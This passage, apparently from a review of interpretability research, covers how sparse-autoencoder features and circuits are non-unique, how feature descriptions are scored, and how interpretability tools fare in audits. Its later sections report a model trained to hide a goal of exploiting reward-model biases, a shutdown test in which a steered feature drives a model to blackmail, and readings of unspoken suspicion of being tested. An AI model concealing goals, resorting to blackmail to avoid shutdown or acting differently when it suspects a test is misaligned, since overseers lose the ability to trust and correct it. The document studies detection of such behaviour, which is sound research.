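Both pairs rebuild every activation exactly, with two features active each time, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. But people would label them differently. If A tracks how angry a text is and B tracks how formal it is, then C is a mixture of the two, which someone might label "official complaint".

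A penalty on activity could even favour the wrong pair. C and D have length 2.24. When rescaled to length 1, they represent the first activation with a total strength of about 4.5, compared with 6 for A and B. A sparse autoencoder that penalises total strength would learn C and D because they lie closer to the data, even if the network uses A and B.

More varied data can distinguish between the two pairs. An angry, informal text might give the activation (3, 0), which is 3A. C and D could rebuild it only as 2C − D, which a sparse autoencoder can't produce because it doesn't allow negative strengths. But if anger and formality always appeared together in the training text, no such activation would occur.

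The choice gets wider when a dictionary has more features than there are dimensions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that recovering the true dictionary then takes strong assumptions, even without any noise. It is easier to say when a known dictionary gives only one way to break down an activation. Suppose two different sets of m features rebuild the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2m feature directions that adds up to zero. So if no 2m directions in the dictionary can cancel out, the breakdown is unique. Nobody knows an efficient way to check this condition for a large dictionary, and a dictionary that meets it may still be the wrong one.

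### The same training with a different seed

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder arrows were each within about 45 degrees of its partner's (a dot product of at least 0.7).

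When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders from different random seeds, only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had good explanations, so a feature can be easy to interpret and yet depend on the seed. Larger dictionaries also had a smaller share of features in common than small ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the space of activations, but that one shouldn't expect it to list everything the model uses.

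Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later got more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. This rate is probably higher than the earlier one partly because these dictionaries were half the size and the researchers compared only the decoder arrows. About 52% of the features came back in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

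Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the space, just as the two pairs above describe one plane with different axes. To see whether this could explain the instability, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 squeezed into a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The experiment shows that crowding features into a small region is enough to make them unstable, though instability in real features may have other causes too.

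More training made the features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the newer type. Stability is therefore not enough to show that a division is correct, because a method could return the same incomplete list of features every time.

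### Larger dictionaries split features and also merge them

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a dictionary of the right size would solve the problem. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of features that don't break down further.

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, its features often split. In one well-known case, a feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate features for the letters, the digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting alone would not be much of a problem, because one could read the larger dictionary as a more detailed version of the smaller one.

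But larger dictionaries also contain new features. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a dictionary of 1,536, one at a time, into a dictionary of 768 for the same layer of GPT-2. The error fell if a feature added something the smaller dictionary had been missing, and rose if it duplicated something already there. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

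Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination and describe the same square with one. The penalty on active features favours the second dictionary, although it contains no information that the first lacks.

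To look for merged features in a real model, Leask and colleagues treated the arrows of a 49,152-feature dictionary as data and trained a second autoencoder on them, with 2,304 features. The second autoencoder broke the arrow for "Einstein" into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the arrows, so "Einstein" may also contain something that isn't in its parts. The researchers doubt that any size gives a canonical dictionary, and advise choosing a size that suits the task.

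### Concepts that need more than one direction

All of these dictionaries assume that each feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Latitude and longitude take up two dimensions, but they can vary independently, so one can treat them as two features. Dog breeds can also each have their own feature, because a dog of one breed isn't also of another. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into parts that are either independent or never active together.

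Researchers grouped autoencoder features with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so you can't tell Tuesday from Sunday by the first number alone. When they changed the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B along the circle, the results suggested that both models use the circle to do arithmetic with days.

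*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary can represent such a shape with a small group of features that spans all of it, or with many features that each cover a stretch. A smooth circle has no natural place to begin or end a stretch, so two dictionaries could divide it differently without either being wrong.

The days of the week may not form a smooth circle, though. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved an early activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at a steady pace. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They then looked for something that the positions between days might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that late times shift a day's activation towards the next day, but in the new tests a clock time moved it by at most 6.3 degrees,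 while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation towards the next day also barely changed the hour the model predicted.

So the model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. This makes a dictionary with one feature per day look more natural, but it would leave out the order of the days.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

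Circuits have the same problem as features. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

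The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit allowed 536 different readings of its neurons as logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

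Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

The result depends on what Méloux and colleagues accept as an explanation. A circuit only has to give the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and each neuron's values only have to split consistently into 0 and 1. XOR also has just four possible inputs. A language model handles far more inputs, which should rule out many false explanations, but it also has vastly more parts from which false explanations can be built.

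The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts carry out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If this is typical, the differences between circuits are fairly harmless, because the circuits give the same account of what the network does. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that different, equally defensible choices in the analysis produce circuits that are not interchangeable.

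### How any network can match any algorithm

Researchers who search for an algorithm inside a network, as Méloux and colleagues did, usually swap activations. For example, an algorithm for completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" might first work out whether the giver was named first or second, and then output the other name. If some part of the activation holds the result of the first step, replacing that part with its counterpart from another sentence should change the answer exactly as the algorithm predicts.

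The relevant part may not be a tidy block of neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, φ, which turns the activation into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and then reverse the map:

new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some entries taken from φ(h′))

Here h and h′ are the activations for the two sentences. The score is the share of swaps that lead to the predicted answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map always exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five conditions:

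- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers.

The second and third conditions are the strongest, though Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting both. The theorem holds because, under these conditions, φ can in effect recognise the input from any activation, do the algorithm's work itself and choose an activation that leads to the required output. A perfect score is therefore evidence only of what φ can compute, not of anything about the network.

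In practice, too, flexible maps matched the algorithm to small Pythia models that couldn't do the task, and even to models with random weights. But the maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so they seem to have memorised a good deal. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. A researcher who reports a match should therefore test it on inputs that differ meaningfully from the training examples.

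Requiring φ to be linear is another safeguard. In the same experiments, the scores of linear maps followed the model's actual ability much more closely. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose the first number in an activation controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and the second records the subject's gender but has no effect. Take two singular subjects of different gender, with activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). A linear map can pick out the diagonal direction, along which the first activation has a component of (1, 1) and the second has none. Replacing the first activation's component with the second's turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). This changes the number that controls the verb, so gender appears to control the verb although the network never uses it.

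### Maps for different purposes

One reply is that a network doesn't need a single correct division. A road map and a geological map divide the same country differently, and both can be accurate. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe a system in different terms and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and accept that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that comparing explanations at different levels of detail requires accepting that there will be more than one explanation.

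This reply works well when the divisions are compatible. For example, one feature for base64 text and three features for its contents can both be correct. The reply works less well for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of detail the same. Two circuits that use different neurons imply different results if one of those neurons is damaged.

Others hope to narrow the choice by adding requirements. Preferring the simplest explanation helps, but in the XOR experiments it didn't narrow the choice to one, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. A stricter requirement is that the parts add up to the whole network. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues imposes this requirement and also seems to avoid endless splitting, at least in a small model.

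Supporters of reading neurons directly have a simpler answer, since the network itself determines its neurons and nobody has to choose a seed or dictionary size. But people still have to choose which neurons explain a given behaviour. In a demonstration by Goodfire, a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", then answered "Simba" after the researchers removed 18 neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how many neurons such a result needs. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in three small models and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

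A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons changed it from "Scar" to "Simba". Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer, which makes sense because a smaller change is then enough. Researchers studying the same model all start with the same neurons, but more than one group of them may count as "the neurons responsible for this answer". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly reports that circuits made of neurons vary a lot between examples of a single task.

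### A theorem about unique features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case for a single correct dictionary. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a true dictionary of M, that combinations of up to 2K arrows never come close to cancelling, and that every set of K features occurs together with freely varying strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary whose arrows are as far from cancelling can describe all the activations with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features would need at least 2K active features for some activations.

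The last condition rules out merged features such as "blue square". Nine merged features are enough if each colour and shape is either present or absent. But if colour and shape vary by degree, one merged feature can't express both how blue something is and how clearly it is a square.

Real dictionaries are too small and never exact, so Peng and colleagues also prove an approximate version. A small dictionary with a suitable number of active features should recover the most common true features, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. With a tiny vocabulary, a single word for the combination might be useful. But describing a tree on its own would then require a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for the tree and the pavement soon become more useful.

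The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components, an older way of finding directions, mostly shared none. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. Leask and colleagues had seen splitting in dictionaries of up to about 98,000 features, but they had not adjusted the number of active features with this theory in mind.

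These results fit the experiments with seeds quite well. Paulo and Belrose found that the features all nine runs shared were the most frequently active, and that the unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Networks probably have a core of common features that any reasonable dictionary will find.

It is much less certain that the theorem's conditions hold in a real language model. The days of the week seem to break one of them, since they don't occur in every combination. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the arrows in trained dictionaries behave well enough, and that even if they do, the usual encoder may be too simple to find the right strengths. Other recent theorems also need strong assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes one that requires extreme sparsity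 and arrows whose dot products with each other are never positive. At most 2d arrows can satisfy that in d dimensions, so a residual stream of 4,096 numbers could hold only 8,192 such features, far fewer than most researchers think it does.

None of these theorems covers circuits, and their guarantees are weakest for rare features. That is a serious gap for an auditor, because a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million conversations would probably depend on rare features. Training several dictionaries and pooling their features would help. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. But an auditor might do better to examine the features they discarded, since a feature found in only one of nine runs may still be involved in a dangerous behaviour.

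## How can a translation be shown to be true?

An auditor who pools several dictionaries may end up with hundreds of thousands of features, most with descriptions that a language model wrote and no person has checked. There is no set of known correct descriptions to compare them with, so researchers have to work out what else should happen if a description is true and check whether it does. The easiest test is whether the description predicts when the feature is active. A stronger test is to change the feature and predict what the model does next. The strongest is to write down an algorithm and check that swapping the network's internal states changes its output exactly as the algorithm implies.

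### Predicting when a feature is active

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that later researchers have reused. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. This costs about $200 per million features. A scoring model then sees the description, but not the feature, and makes predictions about other passages. Three kinds of prediction are common:

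- Simulation: predict how strongly the feature is active at each token. The score is the correlation with the real values.
- Detection: decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- Fuzzing: look at a passage with some tokens marked, and decide whether the marks are in the right places.

The researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. These ratings correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69, simulation scores at 0.60 and detection scores at 0.59, so the automatic scores roughly approximate human judgement. Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two.

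Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing descriptions by scoring each feature on 100 passages where it was active and 100 where it was not. In ordinary text, a typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, and this difference matters a lot. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of a million passages, all of them about golden retrievers, and someone describes it as a feature for dogs. If dogs come up in 10,099 of the million passages, the feature is active in only about 1% of the passages that fit the description.

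| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about dogs | 100 | 9,999 |
| Any other passage | 0 | 989,901 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the active passages that the description gets right, and the inactive passages that it gets right.

balanced accuracy = ½ × (100/100 + 989,901/999,900) = ½ × (1 + 0.99) = 0.995

This looks nearly perfect, but when a passage is about dogs, the feature is active only 1% of the time (100 out of 10,099). The F1 score, which counts correct alarms against both kinds of mistake, is far less flattering:

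F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 9,999 + 0) = 0.02

Testing on a small sample makes the wrong description even harder to detect. A sample of 100 inactive passages contains one passage about dogs on average, but 37% of such samples contain none, and the wrong description then gets a perfect score.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 measures could detect a concept that was too narrow or too broad. They took the concept that best described each neuron and made it too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad by adding an equal number of random labels. Any reasonable measure should give the altered concept a lower score. Balanced accuracy did so for 99% of neurons when the concept was too narrow, but for only 54% when it was too broad. The measures that passed both tests were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the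 precision-recall curve, and the overlap between description and feature (the number of passages where both apply divided by the number where either does).

Correlation passed only when the researchers sampled text evenly. Simulation scoring usually takes a shortcut in which half of the passages are the ones where the feature is most active. With this shortcut, the score fell for only 60% of the concepts that were too broad. But sampling evenly takes a million passages to find 100 in which the golden retriever feature is active. A remedy that needs fewer passages would be to choose inactive passages that are hard to tell apart from active ones, such as passages about other breeds of dog.

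A score should also come out much the same when somebody else repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for about 250 features in each of two language models. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

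A reliability of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. When only the wording of the descriptions changed, the reliability of simulation and detection was between 0.82 and 0.93. When the researchers drew a different random sample of passages from the same collection, reliability was about zero for simulation and no higher than 0.18 for detection. The ten best-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict.

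Average scores were much steadier, so they may still be useful for judging a dictionary as a whole. But even for averages, the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7% of the variation in simulation scores on the smaller model, while the choice of sample accounted for 59%. Some of the differences between collections of text may be real, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but that can't explain why scores differed between two general collections of web text. This is a problem for auditors, who need to trust the description of a particular feature and have little use for an average.

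### Changing a feature and watching the output

A description could predict a feature's activity perfectly and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. The two "green" features from Anthropic's work on feature labels were a harmless example. Goel, Kauvar and Turner also found a more worrying one while looking for features related to desperation. They used a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Several candidate features had similar top passages and promoted similar words, but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. Its connections to later features suggested that it concerned acting out of desperation, while the others concerned talking about it. An auditor who chose a feature to monitor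 by its label could easily have picked the wrong one.

Paulo and colleagues turned this kind of test into a score. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, then show the resulting text to a scoring model. The score is how much more probability the scoring model assigns to the feature's description after reading this text than after reading text written without the change. Any feature will produce an obvious pattern if strengthened enough, so they compare features at equal strength, measured by how much the change shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

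Features that scored well on this test tended to score slightly worse on fuzzing. For instance, one feature made the model write words related to reputation, but the passages in which it was active had no simple common theme, so it would look uninterpretable if judged by prediction alone. A description can therefore be accurate about what activates a feature but useless for understanding its effects, or the reverse, and it seems sensible to report the two scores separately.

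Researchers often test whether a feature matters by removing it, but this can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. A network makes two copies of its input (0 or 1) and outputs 1 if either copy is 1.

| Input | Change | First copy | Second copy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | remove the first copy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
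| 1 | remove the second copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | give the first copy its value from input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either copy changes nothing, so a researcher who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest part that works alone would find one copy and call it the whole mechanism. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, since the two copies are equally simple. The swap in the last row shows that the first copy does affect the output, and the same swap on the second copy shows that the second does too. Only an explanation that includes both copies predicts the results of all the swaps.

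This worked because the network was small enough to try everything. In a language model, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which swaps would expose it. A change can also do more than the researcher intended, which was the main doubt about the vector that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. So if changing a feature has the predicted effect, that is good evidence that the feature matters, but seeing no effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

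### Matching a network to a stated algorithm

Swapping becomes a much stricter test when the researcher has committed to an algorithm, because each swap then has one right answer. Take a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds the first two, holds that subtotal at some known place in its activations, and then adds the third. Run the network on 2 + 3 + 4, but replace the activations at that place with those from 6 + 1 + 5. The subtotal should change from 5 to 7, so the network should output 11. Other hypotheses predict other outputs:

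| What the activations at that place hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 11 |
| The first number only | 13 |
| The final answer | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Swaps are unlikely to succeed at a high rate by luck, because many wrong sums are possible and a single pair of inputs is enough to tell four hypotheses apart.

The test scores one hypothesis at a time, so a high score doesn't rule out an incompatible algorithm that would score just as well. Sutter and colleagues proved that researchers can match almost any algorithm if they use a flexible enough map to find the right place in the activations. Méloux and colleagues add that people usually report the score as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of pairs. If 90 of 100 swaps succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%.

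The larger limitation is that researchers have to write the algorithm down first. This is feasible for sums, and to some extent for grammar, but nobody has a step-by-step account of how a model decides to deceive its user. Researchers can't work out from a sentence such as "the model suspects that this is a test" what the output should be after each swap. For most translations that matter to safety, they therefore have to rely on prediction and intervention, and to ask how good a result would look if there were nothing to find.

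### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many small regions that a few appeared to respond by chance, and the standard methods did not correct for this.

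The equivalent in interpretability is to run a method on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and matching to algorithms all gave plausible explanations of such networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders from trained and randomised language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made the randomised versions by replacing the weights with random numbers of about the same size. They then trained autoencoders on the activations, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the randomised versions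 overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap was wider in small models. As a further control, the researchers replaced the trained model's list of numbers for each word with random noise that changed every time the word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance.

That last control suggests an explanation. Even in a network with random weights, the word "Tuesday" starts as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers transform that list without mixing it up with everything else. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

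Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the two cases, namely how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Features from randomised networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract concepts. The researchers criticise the average score because it gives simple and abstract features equal credit, but they stress that they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

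Random networks can also serve as a yardstick for a single result. Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculating:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 8 of 100 random copies do as well as the real network, p is 9/101, or about 0.09. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the finding could be a fluke. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05, so the check doesn't have to take much computation. One test of it used probes that detect whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. When the probes detected parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

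This doesn't mean that BERT ignores whether a review is positive. The word "terrible" suggests a negative review before any layer processes it, and a probe can still detect it after random layers. In another of their tests, on Pythia 160M, probes given only the initial lists for the words in places' names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random layers, this fell to 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. The trained layers therefore add something, but a good deal less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

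Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder. In some versions they fixed either the encoder or the features' directions at random values. In another they let the directions move, but kept each one within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. For autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, they report:

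| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic score for descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting named concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling because editing facts is a causal test, which should be harder to pass by accident. But these autoencoders are less random than they sound. A direction with 80% of its length along a random arrow can still have 60% along a perpendicular direction learned in training (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and the rest of the autoencoder trains freely. The results are strong evidence that these four tests can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one, but weaker evidence that no good dictionary exists.

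The same researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. The researchers could measure this only because they knew the true features, which nobody could have worked out from the reconstruction alone.

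### An audit with a planted secret

Audits with planted goals provide a known answer against which to check a translation of a real language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers at Anthropic had trained in two stages. In the first, the model read documents about an invented paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, on the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly favour. Some are harmless, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model's secret goal is to do whatever it believes a reward model would score highly.

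The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked knowledge of the published work on the model being audited. It could prompt that model and, in some runs, also search the training data or use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. It had to find the root cause of the misbehaviour and as many of the resulting habits as possible.

Earlier auditing agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The first autoencoder may have been only an indirect way to search the documents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text alone.

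Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, counting one as a success if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until Opus's grades agreed with theirs, after which they made no more changes.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder |
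|---|---|---|
| None | no reliable benefit | agents could find the root cause |
| Both stages | no reliable benefit | agents found the root cause more often |
| First stage only | no reliable benefit | no benefit, because searching alone worked well |

In a typical success without any training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and ran the natural language autoencoder on the answer. The autoencoder described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other habits. The natural language autoencoder pointed agents to the habits' common cause, though it did not help them find more of the habits.

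Agents did better with only the first stage of the data than with all of it. They seem to have assumed that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they searched those first when they had them. When they had only the first stage, they searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

This test is more demanding than scoring descriptions, because a fluent but false description would have misled the agent. It was still easier than a real audit, because the researchers read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the secret would have no reason to prefer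 the earlier layer, and would have to train several autoencoders at considerable expense.

It's also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights also reflected training on the invented paper. It could have decoded from an activation only that the model was adding chocolate to a recipe, and produced the phrase about reward models from what it had learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the autoencoder drew out knowledge the model already had. The source hardly matters to an auditor, who can use the clue either way, but it matters a lot if the answer is to count as evidence that the descriptions report what the model was representing at that moment. Starting the verbalizer from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which wasn't trained on text about the Oxford study, would help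 to show which information came from the activations. The experiments with the word game Taboo did something similar, and their verbalizers still found the secret words some of the time.

### Readings of a belief that nobody can check

Researchers can't test every reading by planting a secret in the model. If a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so, for example, they have no record of the suspicion to compare the reading with. But they can change the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion, and check whether the readings move in the same direction.

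Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated written descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. In one run of the blackmail test, the model declined and didn't mention a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how often the model suspected a test, the researchers generated descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens in each response. A grading model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers counted a response as suspicious if at least one did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

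The researchers first compared seven tests of alignment and nine of ability with records of real work and conversations. Among 50 transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, the method flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated this as an approximate noise level. The method's flag rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate of voiced suspicion exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

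The second comparison used steering. The researchers derived a direction for "being tested" from a pair of prompts, then pushed the model's activations towards or away from it. On all six tests, the readings rose when they pushed towards it and fell when they pushed away. These included two knowledge tests in which the model's output expressed no suspicion of being tested.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more natural. One chemistry question was originally a list of measurements with four lettered options, and the new version opened with "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab". The readings were the same or lower for all eleven tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

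The three results support each other, but each has another possible explanation. Some of the descriptions counted as suspicious only mentioned a format, such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A person can recognise an exam question without believing they are sitting an exam. The third comparison can't separate the two, because rewriting the question removes the format along with the suspicion. Steering can't separate them either, because it puts the idea of a test directly into the activations, and a good verbalizer should mention that idea whether or not the model believes it is being tested. The method does seem to detect something about testing in the activations. Whether that amounts to a belief is the question Chalmers raises about concepts and attitudes.

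The numbers also depend on the rule for counting. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would produce at least one in about 5% of responses. With a 1% chance, it would be 39%. The method can also miss real cases. When suspicion shows up at only 1% of the tokens in a long response, a random sample of 50 will miss it 61% of the time. The noise level is uncertain too. A rate of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test that scored 6% would not clearly differ from ordinary use.

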